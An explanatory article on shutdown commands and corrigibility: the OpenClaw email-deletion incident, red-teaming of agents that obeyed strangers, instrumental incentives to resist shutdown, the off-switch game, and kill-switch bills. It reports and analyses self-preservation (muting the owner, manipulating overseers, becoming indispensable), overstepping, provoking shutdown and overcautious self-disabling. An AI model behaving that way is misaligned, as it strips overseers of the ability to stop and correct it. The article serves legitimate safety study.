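# Shutdown commands as a last resort: agents that ignore them and agents that stop too readily

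## What is a shutdown command for, and how can an agent mishandle it?

A shutdown command is an instruction to an AI agent to stop acting. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on the world, such as by sending an email instead of only drafting it. The command is for cases where gentler correction has failed because the agent has misunderstood its task or is pursuing a goal nobody intended. It works only if the agent complies or cannot prevent the stop.

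In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs safety research at Meta, gave an AI agent access to her email. The agent, an open-source assistant called OpenClaw that manages inboxes and calendars, began rapidly deleting her mail even though she had told it to confirm with her before acting. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026), and she ran to the computer to stop it there. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of messages.

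Yue had first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, where it behaved well. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, she believes that the larger volume of real mail triggered compaction, in which the software compresses the agent's record of a conversation that has grown too long. An instruction can drop out in the process. That explains the missing confirmation better than it explains why the agent ignored her later stop messages. Nothing in her account suggests that it ignored them because it was trying to survive.

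Suppose a developer fixes this by making the agent halt at any message that tells it to stop. An email from a prankster, or a newsletter with "stop" in its subject line, could then halt the agent before it had filed anything. Yue would have no reason to keep such an agent, even though it would never delete her mail against her wishes.

An agent can mishandle a shutdown command by ignoring it or by stopping too readily. It ignores the command if it keeps working afterwards, or if it prevents people from giving the command or putting it into effect. It stops too readily if it shuts down without good reason or whenever anyone tells it to, or if it tries to cause its own shutdown. The line between ignoring a command and obeying it is not always clear. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), a test of agents told to halt in the middle of a task, counts an agent as non-compliant if it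 finishes two remaining harmless steps and then reports the halt, but distinguishes this from defiance.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) starts with the red stop button beside an escalator. The button can fail because nobody presses it. In February 2026, at a station near Boston, riders passed a man trapped at the foot of an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button. It can also fail because somebody presses it for no reason and the sudden halt injures riders. In both cases people are at fault, and the escalator responds correctly to the button. An agent, however, can also mishandle the stop command itself.

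The idea of controlling thinking machines by cutting their power goes back at least to Turing (1951), in *A Transcript of Turing's Lecture*, the text of his BBC talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, broadcast on 15 May 1951. He imagined people keeping such machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but mentioned this only in passing, while remarking that humanity ought to feel humbled even if it worked. He did not discuss whether a machine cleverer than its operators would let them turn it off.

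### Why almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown

The usual answer to that question uses terms from decision theory. A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is, judged by the agent's goal. A belief is a probability that the agent assigns to something it is unsure of. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Thornley stresses in *The Shutdown Problem* that the probabilities are the agent's own, and they can be wrong.

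Suppose an email agent's goal is a sorted inbox. A finished job has a utility of 10 and an unfinished one has a utility of 0. The agent believes there is a 40% chance that its owner will stop it partway, so if it just starts sorting, its expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. It could instead first mute messages from the owner's phone. Muting takes time and lowers the utility of the finished job slightly, say to 9, but no command will then get through, so the expected utility is 9. An agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility will mute the phone.

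The agent in this example avoids shutdown because it can't sort mail while it is off, not because it fears death or values staying on for its own sake. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, made this argument for goal-seeking systems in general. The accompanying talk, transcribed in Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, uses the example of a chess-playing robot. A future without power contains no chess, so it is worth very little by the robot's own measure. The robot will therefore act to stay plugged in, and its owner can't assume that she will be able to unplug it if it misbehaves. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, made the same point in a line that Thornley quotes, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

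An agent with a job to finish has a reason to resist shutdown, even if it has no preference between existing and not existing. The reason is instrumental, meaning that survival is a means to whatever else the agent is after. Some people have replied that a machine has no reason to resist unless somebody programs it to want to preserve itself, but *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) answers that the incentive is "not caused by a built-in instinct".

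There are exceptions to "almost any goal". Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, mentions "perverse" goals such as turning oneself off, but considers them irrelevant to most real systems. A more practical limit is that the agent has to know about the switch and be able to do something about it. Thornley's example of an agent that can do neither is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, likewise find it straightforward to make a simple program stop at the press of a button. They worry about an agent that can consider disabling the shutdown code, physically blocking the button, talking its programmers out of pressing it, or building a second agent that has no button.

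Other reasons can also outweigh an agent's reason to resist shutdown. If the email agent puts the chance of a stop at 5% instead of 40%, continuing to work without muting the phone is worth 9.5, which is better than muting it at 9. Omohundro told his audience flatly that the chess robot will resist, but the abstract of his paper more carefully describes the drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". That is about as much as the argument supports, because the strength of the pressure to resist depends on the agent's beliefs and on what it would lose by resisting.

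Real agents may not maximise expected utility at all, and nobody writes a table of utilities into a language model. Omohundro defends treating them as utility maximisers by citing a theorem from economics that an agent is open to exploitation if it does not behave as if it were maximising some utility function. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up anywhere better. Competition, or an agent's own efforts at self-improvement, should remove such circular preferences, but this is a claim about where capable systems will end up and is weaker evidence about the ones people use now. Thornley needs to assume only that an agent acts as though it had beliefs and preferences.

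The email agent's calculation treats its owner's command exactly like a power cut. It leaves out the possibility that she sent the command because the agent was doing something wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built the off-switch game, a small model of a human, a robot and a switch, to account for that possibility.

### Four ways of stopping too readily

An agent can shut itself off when nothing called for it. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a handful of OpenClaw agents that had their own email accounts and almost unrestricted access to their virtual machines. One agent got into a conflict about keeping something confidential. It had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email client entirely, without any robust check that the sensitive information was gone. The fault is the same as in an unnecessary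 full shutdown, on a smaller scale, because the agent took away its own means of working without achieving its purpose.

Another fault is obeying a stop command from anyone, whether or not they have the authority to give it. Shapira and colleagues distinguish an agent's owner, who sets it up and has administrative control over it, from non-owners, who are everyone else who talks to it. Their agents repeatedly followed instructions from non-owners, and impersonating the owner was one of the attacks that exposed a weakness. An agent that follows other instructions from strangers will probably also stop when they tell it to. It makes sense to let any passer-by stop an escalator because, as Perez points out, the hazard is easy to see and pressing the button is generally safe. But when an agent is halfway through moving a company's files, a bystander may not know whether anything is wrong, and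 stopping at the wrong moment can leave things worse than finishing or never starting.

The most alarming kind comes from an attempt to fix the opposite failure. Suppose a developer wants to stop the agent from muting phones, and so raises the utility of shutdown in the earlier example from 0 to 20. Getting on with the work now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14. Deleting something precious, so that the owner is certain to send the command, has a utility of 20. The agent now has a reason to misbehave to provoke the command. The command would work every time, but the agent would do the damage because the switch exists. Soares and colleagues describe how an agent that values shutdown highly and cannot press its own button may deliberately do harm to convince its programmers to press it.

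The developer might then try setting shutdown at exactly 10, level with the finished job. In this simple case the agent gains nothing by muting the phone and nothing by provoking its owner. It is indifferent to shutdown. Unfortunately it is also indifferent to whether the switch works. If the link to the phone breaks, the agent's expected utility stays at 10, and it has no reason to spend even a minute on repairs. Soares and colleagues give the case of an agent that starts a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. If making the machines obey a shutdown command costs any time or computing power at all, their indifferent agent will not bother. Calling this "stopping too readily" stretches the phrase, since the diggers might never stop. It belongs here because the agent is casual about the switch, and because the fault turns up when designers try to make shutdown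 acceptable to the agent. (The actual utility functions that Soares and colleagues studied are more elaborate than these round numbers.)

### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

The word for what people want instead is "corrigible". An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. Soares and colleagues set at least four conditions:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
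2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

Shutdown is the crudest form of correction. Soares and colleagues chose it as a small test case for the other forms and called this case the shutdown problem. In Thornley's version, the problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The failures described so far differ in which of these requirements they violate.

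| What the agent does | Which of Thornley's requirements it breaks | Which condition of corrigibility it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on after the command | Shut down when someone presses the button | Tolerate attempts to turn it off |
| Keeps people from giving the command | Do not prevent the pressing | Preserve the ability to shut it down; also the ban on deception, if it deceives |
| Shuts itself off needlessly | Otherwise work competently | None |
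| Obeys anyone who says stop | Otherwise work competently | None |
| Provokes the command | Do not cause the pressing | Do not manipulate the programmers |
| Neglects the switch | None, until someone presses it and nothing happens | Repair or report broken safety measures; preserve the ability to shut it down |

Corrigibility alone does not rule out a useless agent. For example, an agent that switches itself off at nine every morning does not obviously violate any of the four conditions. Soares and colleagues address this in a separate list of demands for the shutdown problem, which adds that the agent should have no incentive to press its own button and should otherwise pursue its normal goal. Thornley's requirements have the opposite gap. He notes that they leave out parts of corrigibility, including that the agent should repair the button and that any new agents it builds should also be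 obedient.

Neither list adequately covers the agent that obeys strangers. Thornley assumes for simplicity that all humans want the same thing, so the question of who presses the button never comes up, and obeying a stranger counts only as poor work. Soares and colleagues write of "the programmers" and do not say what the agent should do when someone else gives the order. Perez, by contrast, thinks the main question the law has yet to settle is who may stop a system, and on what evidence. The EU's AI Act, for example, calls for a "stop" button or something similar on high-risk systems, but in his reading it is rarely specific enough to say who may use it.

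Thornley demands competence as well as safety for a practical reason. If researchers can offer only an agent that reliably shuts down and does little else, AI developers may choose to build useful agents that don't reliably shut down.

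## When is a shutdown command worth having as a last resort?

If an agent always stopped when stopping was best, nobody would need to command it to stop. In *The Off-Switch Problem*, a lecture on ways of making agents accept shutdown, Nalisnick starts with such an agent and works out what changes once it can be wrong about what is best.

Nalisnick breaks the encounter between agent and human into three steps. The agent decides what to do, the human decides whether to use the off switch, and then the agent decides whether to shut down or carry on. An escalator makes no decision after somebody presses its stop button, but an agent, he writes, "must agree to shut down", so the command's value depends on what the agent does at that point.

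### Why compliance can't depend on the agent's agreement

Nalisnick sets the utility of shutting down at zero. He first supposes that the agent's utility function is exact, so that a plan scores above zero only if it is good for people and below zero only if it is bad for them. The expected utility of the agent's first decision is then the sum of these terms:

- P(no command) × expected utility if no command comes
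- P(command) × P(agent carries on) × expected utility of carrying on against the command
- P(command) × P(agent shuts down) × 0

The last term is always zero, so after a command the agent only has to check whether carrying on scores above zero. Suppose an email agent is halfway through sorting an inbox and finishing is worth 6. It ignores its owner's command and finishes, which leaves her better off. If finishing were worth −6, the agent would shut down, but it would have done that without the command, so the command never improves the result.

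Nalisnick argues that, in practice, designers can only approximate the true utility function. Suppose the agent again scores its plan at 6, but the plan's true value is −500 because it deletes a folder that the owner can't replace. The agent's arithmetic is the same as before, so it ignores the command again, and this time she loses the folder.

An approximate score can also be too low. The agent then shuts itself off when it should have carried on, which a shutdown command can't fix. The command prevents harm only when the agent wrongly expects good results.

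An agent can end up in that position in several ways. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) mentions developers specifying the wrong goal, as when training for user approval made models flatter people too much. An agent may also learn the right goal badly, or apply it badly in unfamiliar situations, and people may change their minds about what they want. Even an agent with a perfect goal can go wrong if it has its facts wrong, for example if it believes a backup of the folder exists when there is none.

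The agent can't pick out these cases for itself. Its plan scores above zero when it is right and also when it is wrong, and if it could tell the difference it would correct the score. An agent that obeys only when it agrees with the command will therefore carry on in exactly the cases where the owner needs it to stop. Nalisnick concludes that people should be able to shut an agent down even when it expects positive utility from continuing. The agent may treat the command as evidence that its score is wrong, as the robot in the off-switch game does, but a sufficiently confident agent will set that evidence aside. (Nalisnick goes on to consider giving the agent a utility bonus for shutting down, which brings problems of its own.)

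### What the command is worth

Obedience without agreement has a price, because the agent will also stop when it was right and the human was wrong. Whether the price is worth paying depends on how often each case comes up and how much is at stake. Compared with simply letting the agent run, the net value of a shutdown command for one job is

h·d·r·L − (1 − h)·f·G

where

- h is the chance that the agent's plan is harmful,
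- d is the chance that the human notices a harmful plan and commands a stop,
- r is the chance that the agent obeys in those cases,
- L is the loss that stopping averts,
- f is the chance that the human needlessly stops a harmless job, and
- G is the good lost when that happens.

The formula assumes that the agent obeys every needless command.

In an example with invented figures, an email agent does 10,000 jobs. In each of 100 jobs (h = 0.01), its plan would cost the owner $1,000. She notices half of these (d = 0.5) and sends 50 useful shutdown commands. She also misjudges 5% of the 9,900 harmless jobs (f = 0.05) and stops 495 of them, losing $10 each time, or $4,950 in all.

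If the agent obeys 99% of the useful commands, it saves her $49,500 on average. After subtracting the cost of the needless stops, she is $44,550 better off, or about $4.46 per job. If it obeys only 10% of the useful commands, it saves her $5,000 on average, but the needless stops cost nearly as much, leaving her $50 better off, or half a cent per job. If r fell to just under 10%, she would do better with no command.

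The second agent still obeys 500 of the 545 commands, or about 92%, of which 5 are useful and 495 needless. A developer who checked only how often the agent obeys would probably be satisfied, even though the switch is practically worthless.

An agent could fall into this pattern by obeying shutdown commands when it thinks little is at stake and resisting them when it thinks the job is important. It could easily resist while carrying out a harmful plan, since it will choose a very damaging plan only if it badly overestimates the plan's value.

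Compare an agent that ignores nine out of ten commands at random. It obeys only 10% of them overall, but it also spares the owner most of her own mistakes, so its switch is worth about 45 cents per job. That is ninety times as much as the switch on the agent that obeys 92% of the time. To find out whether a switch works, a tester needs to know how often the agent obeys when it is confident and wrong. (The compliance rates that researchers have measured in real systems come later.)

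The other terms in the formula can make a shutdown switch as useless as disobedience can. In the last three rows of this table, the agent obeys 99% of useful commands and all needless ones.

| Change to the example | Commands the agent obeys | Net value per job |
|---|---|---|
| None (r = 0.99) | 99.9% | $4.46 |
| Agent ignores nine in ten useful commands (r = 0.10) | 92% | $0.005 |
| Agent ignores nine in ten commands of either kind | 10% | $0.45 |
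| Owner notices only one harmful plan in twenty (d = 0.05) | over 99.9% | $0 |
| Owner stops half of all harmless jobs (f = 0.5) | over 99.9% | $0 |
| Stopping averts only a tenth of the loss (L = $100) | 99.9% | $0 |

The zeros are exact only because the original benefit was ten times the cost and each of those rows changes one side by a factor of ten. In reality, the quantities also affect one another. For example, an agent that hides its plans lowers d and may raise f as the owner grows suspicious.

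### The human has to know when to stop the agent

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, treat the human's knowledge as part of being in control. Their running example is a future chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. If a user tells it to stop, it might open a new window and carry on. It might also keep her talking without disobeying any command, by steering the conversation so that she never asks it to stop.

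Carey and Everitt require obedience, vigilance and caution. They define obedience as

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

where H = 0 is a request to shut down and S = 0 is the shutdown of the agent along with any further agents it has created. The "do" means that the request may arrive for any reason at all, including in a situation where this particular human would never have sent it. An agent that has obeyed every command so far can therefore still fail the test.

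The human is vigilant if she requests shutdown whenever letting the agent continue has lower expected utility than stopping it, given what she can observe. A vigilant human can still miss some harmful plans, and if she can observe very little, vigilance may require her to always stop the agent.

The email example works out this way. An average job gains 0.99 × $10 = $9.90 and loses 0.01 × $1,000 = $10, so the agent loses ten cents per job if nobody ever stops it. An owner who can't tell one job from another would have to stop them all. An owner who can spot half of the harmful plans, and whose agent obeys 99% of the time, gains about $4.36 per job. Carey and Everitt likewise note that a human who always requests shutdown counts as vigilant, and that she can be vigilant with fewer requests if she has more information about what the agent will do.

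The agent is partly responsible for keeping the human vigilant. If it avoids shutdown by threatening or deceiving the human, or by withholding information, it fails even if it has never disobeyed. For this reason, Carey and Everitt treat control as a joint property of an agent and a particular human. An engineer who understands the agent's plans might be able to control it, while a customer who doesn't understand them might not.

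### Stopping has to be safe

An agent can obey every command and keep its owner well informed, yet be impossible to stop in practice because it has made itself indispensable. Suppose the email agent moves the owner's passwords into a store that only it can open. She knows this, and knows it would shut down if she asked, but she doesn't ask because she would be locked out of her accounts. Carey and Everitt rule this out with a requirement they call caution, written as E[U with S = 0] ≥ 0. It means that shutting the agent down must have an expected utility for the human at least as high as a neutral level, which they set at zero.

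They prove that an agent meeting all of these conditions has non-negative expected utility for the human. Whenever carrying on would be worse than stopping, the vigilant human requests shutdown and the obedient agent shuts down. Otherwise, carrying on is at least as good as stopping. The agent therefore does at least as well as if it always stopped, and caution ensures that always stopping would do no harm on average. Like the conditions of corrigibility, this guarantee does not rule out a useless agent.

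Carey and Everitt require obedience with certainty, whereas the owner in the email example did well with 99%. They argue that under any weaker requirement, the human could suffer because she failed to control the agent. Judging an email agent by its average result is sensible because it will do thousands of small jobs and the owner can absorb a bad one. It is much less sensible when L is a loss that no amount of email work could make up for.

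They also give a reason to doubt that an agent can harmlessly ignore commands, even when it has its owner's values exactly right. One version of their chatbot manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what she tells it, yet it still shuts down whenever her real values call for it. She gets the right outcome but has no control over it. If she came to care simply about being obeyed, the same behaviour would give her a utility of −1, while shutting the chatbot down would give her 0. Nalisnick's exact utility function avoids this objection only if it includes whatever value people put on being in charge and is updated when they change their minds.

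A harder problem is that vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function, which designers can only approximate. If they had it, they could build an agent to maximise it and would have much less use for commands. Carey and Everitt concede this and look for substitutes that don't need full knowledge of what people value. AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan in front of the human, interpretability tools (which examine a model's internal workings) could detect lying, and training could favour actions whose effects are small or reversible. Carey and Everitt expect some existing methods to fall short of the certainty their definition requires, and they leave open how close a method must come.

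How an agent can stop safely also depends on what it is doing. Carey and Everitt note, for example, that directly switching off a system in charge of an electricity network could be dangerous. It could also be useless if the system has already handed its work to other agents. Ideally, they write, an agent that shuts down should stop influencing the world and responsibly hand control back to the user. An agent that halts as soon as it is told to may not achieve this.

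Businesses that have built AI into their daily work face a milder version of the same difficulty. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that losing a model could disrupt such work overnight. Charlotte Wilson of Check Point, another security company, doubts that anyone could find every copy of an AI system that runs on phones, laptops and data centres. Both companies sell protection against such problems, but Carey and Everitt make the same points about power networks and delegated work. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, also cited by ITPro, 79% had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time.

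### Stops imposed from outside

A shutdown command works through the agent's own decision, whereas cutting its power or revoking its access can work whatever the agent decides. Carey and Everitt's model also allows for the second kind of shutdown, as a request that takes effect immediately and overrides the agent. Two American proposals from 2026 would make companies keep the means to stop their systems, whether or not the systems cooperate. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would require this of the developers of the most powerful systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. The bill was introduced on 23 July and was still in a House committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order on 18 September that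 asked for recommendations but did not yet oblige anyone to install a switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The resulting report of 16 November proposes letting state officials halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic threat, but UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the report is not binding and that the state has no such power today. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that by 26 November Newsom was asking lawmakers to pass a draft within a month. Under either proposal the company would have to comply, and the federal bill would impose fines of up to $20 million a day on a company that defied an emergency order. Somebody would still have to notice the danger in time and be able to stop the system safely, and the switch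 would have to be out of the agent's reach.

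## Why would a robot in the off-switch game let itself be switched off?

In the off-switch game, the robot can disable its off switch and carry on, and it will do so if that gives a better result by its own measure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that if the human never makes a mistake, disabling the switch is never better than leaving it alone, and is strictly worse if the robot thinks its plan could turn out either well or badly for her.

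The email agent that muted its owner's phone aimed to sort the inbox. The robot in the game instead aims to do whatever is good for the human, but it doesn't know exactly what that is.

### A robot that has to find out what the human wants

The off-switch game is one of a family of models called assistance games. In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell described an assistance game as a decision problem with two players, a person and an AI system, who share a goal. The person knows the goal, and the system has to learn it by interacting with her. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) builds on Russell's principles for such machines. The robot should maximise the satisfaction of human preferences, start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about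 them.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the mathematical version. The human's reward function is drawn at random from a range of possibilities. Only the human sees which one it is, but both players receive the same reward, which the function assigns to what they do. In one example, a robot has to make paperclips and staples for a human without knowing which she prefers. It can make 50 of each, or 90 of one kind. If it considers every mix of preferences equally likely, it should make 50 of each, for an average reward of 50 rather than 45. But the human goes first and makes two items herself. If she simply makes what she likes and produces two paperclips, the robot learns that she prefers paperclips. Making 90 paperclips is now worth 67.5 on average, so the robot should do that.

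A machine with a fixed goal has no use for such hints. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of recommendation systems that promote addictive or extremist content. Such a system is good at maximising engagement, the goal its designers wrote down, but it can't detect that they meant something else because its calculations include only the written goal. A robot in an assistance game is uncertain about the intended goal, so its calculations allow for a gap between that goal and the written one.

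Most work on assistance games is theoretical. A recent exception, *AssistanceZero* (2025), studies an assistant that helps a person build a structure in the video game Minecraft without knowing in advance what the person wants to build.

### The rules

The off-switch game has one human, one robot and one action the robot could take, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a. The action's value to the human is U. Switching the robot off has a value of zero, so she is better off with the action if U is positive and would rather have the robot switched off if U is negative.

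The human knows U but can't directly tell the robot what it is, so the robot has only a belief about it. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, model this as an opening move by Nature, which picks U and shows it only to the human. The robot may be uncertain about her tastes or about the facts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that knows her tastes perfectly could still be unaware of some fact that makes its plan disastrous.

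The robot moves first and has three choices:

- It can act, which means carrying out a without giving the human a say. Disabling the switch is one way to do this.
- It can wait, written w(a), which means proposing a and leaving the decision to the human.
- It can shut itself off, written s.

If the robot waits, the human either switches it off or lets it go ahead, and in the second case it does what it proposed. The payoffs are:

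| Robot's move | If the human chooses "off" | If the human chooses "go ahead" |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, w(a) | 0 | U |
| Act, a | U | U |
| Shut itself off, s | 0 | 0 |

Each cell has only one number because both players receive the same payoff. The human's choice affects the result only in the first row.

The off-switch game has no equivalent of the last step in Nalisnick's three-step description of a shutdown, where the agent decides whether to obey. A robot that waits for the human's answer has to follow it, so the only way to ignore her is to act without waiting.

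The robot also gets no reward for approval itself. If the human approved a harmful action, the robot would still get the negative U. *AssistanceZero* contrasts assistance games with the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, which can reward a system for deceiving its raters.

### Deleting a folder

Suppose the robot manages a human's email and is considering whether to delete a folder of old messages. It believes there is an 80% chance that she would be glad to be rid of the folder, which makes deleting it worth +10. There is a 20% chance that the folder contains something she needs, which makes deleting it worth −20. The expected utilities of the robot's moves are:

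- act: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- shut itself off: 0
- wait: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

If the robot couldn't ask the human, it would delete the folder, and on these numbers it would be right to. Waiting for her answer is worth twice as much as deleting the folder without asking, because she says no exactly when deleting it would hurt her. Waiting therefore avoids all of the possible loss without giving up any of the possible gain.

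When the human says no, the robot lowers its estimate of the value of deleting the folder from 4 to −20, because it now knows that she needs the folder. This avoids the problem with an agent that obeys only when it agrees, because the command itself changes the estimate that made the robot disagree.

### The incentive to defer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure how much the robot gains by waiting. Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets the action go ahead when its value is U. The incentive to defer is then

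Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max{E[U], 0}

where E stands for the average over the robot's belief. The first term is the expected utility of waiting. The second is the expected utility of whichever is better, acting at once or shutting itself off. If Δ is positive, the robot waits. In the folder example Δ is 8 − 4 = 4.

A rational human, in the game's sense, has π(U) = 1 when U is zero or more and π(U) = 0 when U is negative. Theorem 1 says that with such a human

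1. Δ is never negative, and
2. Δ is strictly positive if the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

To prove this, split the robot's belief into two quantities:

- the upside, which is the probability that U is positive times its average value when it is, and
- the downside, which is the probability that U is negative times the average size of the loss when it is.

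The folder has an expected upside of 0.8 × 10 = 8 and an expected downside of 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the robot acts at once, its expected utility is 8 − 4 = 4. If it shuts itself off, its utility is 0. If it waits for the human to decide, its expected utility is 8, because a rational human allows every good action and blocks every bad one.

Waiting therefore beats acting by the amount of the downside, and it beats shutting off by the amount of the upside. Since Δ compares waiting with the better of the two alternatives, it equals the smaller of these margins:

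Δ = min{upside, downside}

Neither quantity can be negative, which proves the first part. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, both quantities are above zero, which proves the second part.

The proof makes no assumption about the shape of the robot's belief. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same result in a version of the game where the human first communicates her preferences and the robot uses them to estimate her utilities.

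### How confidence weakens the incentive

A robot that is nearly sure of its plan still has a reason to wait, but it may gain very little by doing so. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates this with an example of Russell's, in which an assistant, Rob, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking's value to her is between −40 and 60, with all values in that range equally likely. Booking at once has an expected utility of 10. Asking first has an expected utility of 18, because there is a 60% chance that she approves and the average value is then 30. Rob therefore gains 8 by asking. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, Rob is 90% sure that she would like the hotel. Booking at once is then worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so Rob gains only 0.5.

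Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot the same effect for beliefs that follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The standard deviation measures how spread out the belief is, and so how much doubt the robot has. With a mean of 1, the figures work out as follows:

| Standard deviation of the robot's belief | Chance that the action is harmful | Expected utility of waiting | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
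| 4 | 40% | 2.15 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 31% | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 16% | 1.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 1.004 | 0.004 |

Acting at once is worth 1 in every row. Δ falls towards zero as the doubt does, but much faster. Halving the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 cuts Δ to about a twentieth. A more attractive action also weakens the incentive. Raising the mean from 1 to 3 while keeping the standard deviation at 2 lowers Δ from 0.40 to about 0.06.

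The size of the possible loss matters as well as its probability. Suppose the robot is 99.9% sure that an action is worth +10. If the remaining 0.1% stands for a loss of 20, Δ is only 0.02. If it stands for a loss of 5,000, Δ is 5, which is more than in the folder example even though the robot is much more confident. So a robot can be very sure of itself and still have a strong reason to ask, provided that it takes the disaster into account. All these figures come from the robot's own belief, and a disaster to which it gives no probability adds nothing to Δ. (How much doubt a designer should give it is a separate question, because doubt has costs of its own.)

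### Waiting as free information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning exactly analogous to a well-known theorem about the value of information. Neth uses the version that Good proved in 1967. Suppose someone has to choose among several options and can look at some evidence first, free of charge. If she maximises expected utility and is certain to update her beliefs correctly, she never expects to do worse by looking. In symbols,

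Σ P(e) × max E[utility given e] ≥ max E[utility]

where e runs over the things she might learn and each maximum is over her options. The left side is the value of looking and then choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The inequality holds because she can always look and then do what she would have done anyway. Looking is worth something when at least one possible finding would change her choice.

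In the folder example, the robot can delete the folder or shut itself off, and the evidence is the human's answer. Deleting is best after a yes and is worth 10, while shutting off is best after a no and is worth 0. The average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, the same as the value of waiting.

Her answer shows only whether U is positive or negative, but that is all the robot needs, because with just two options, knowing the exact value would never change its choice.

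Neth points out that the analogy isn't perfect. Someone who looks at free evidence can still choose any of their options afterwards, but a robot that waits for the human's answer can't delete the folder after she says no. This makes no difference if the human is perfectly rational, since the robot would never want to overrule her. If her answer might be misleading, though, the robot can value hearing it and still refuse to be bound by it.

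### A human is different from lightning

Everything so far depends on the human pressing the switch for a reason. Suppose instead that a random event, such as lightning striking the power line, switches the robot off in 20% of cases. The robot has the same belief about the folder as before. If it leaves the switch connected, it has an 80% chance of going ahead with an action worth 4 on average, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. Disabling the switch and acting at once is worth 4, so the robot disables it.

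By the robot's estimate, a rational human would also switch it off in 20% of cases. But waiting is worth 8 with the human and 3.2 with the lightning, because the human switches the robot off only in the cases where the folder matters. The lightning shuts it down at random, mostly in cases where the robot would have done some good.

The robot gains nothing by waiting if the switch is random. If the action goes ahead with probability p regardless of its value, waiting is worth p × E[U]. That lies between zero, which the robot gets by shutting itself off, and E[U], which it gets by acting, so waiting can tie with the better of these but can't beat it.

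The email agent that muted its owner's phone regarded its goal as settled and her command as outside interference with no corrective value. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the human's power to override an agent as a disadvantage to the agent whatever its goal, but limits its argument to agents that reason this way.

Doubt alone doesn't stop a robot from disabling its off switch either, because doubt affects the robot's behaviour only when somebody can resolve it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent with no way to learn more about its goal can replace all its doubt with a single average and behave exactly as before. A robot facing lightning may know that deleting the folder could be worth +10 or −20, but it will act just as it would if it were certain the value was 4.

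### Why certainty undoes the result

Now suppose the robot is certain of U. The formula for Δ becomes much simpler:

- if U is zero or more, Δ = −U × (1 − π(U))
- if U is negative, Δ = U × π(U)

(The preprint swaps these two cases.) Neither expression can be positive. The first is negative if the human might block a good action, and the second is negative if she might allow a bad one. Waiting is therefore optimal for a robot that is certain of its goal only if the human is perfectly rational, which is Corollary 1 of the paper.

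For example, suppose a robot is certain that its action is worth 4. If the human wrongly presses the switch 1% of the time, waiting for her decision is worth only 3.96, so the robot acts at once. Because it is already certain, it expects to learn nothing from her decision, and waiting only adds the risk that she will stop it by mistake.

Even with a perfect human, waiting is optimal only in the sense that it ties with the best alternative. Waiting and acting are both worth 4, so Δ is exactly zero, although Nalisnick's slides and Wängberg and colleagues both describe it as positive in this case. If asking took any time at all, the tie would break and the robot would stop asking. Like the indifferent agent that Soares and colleagues described, the robot also has no reason to repair a broken switch.

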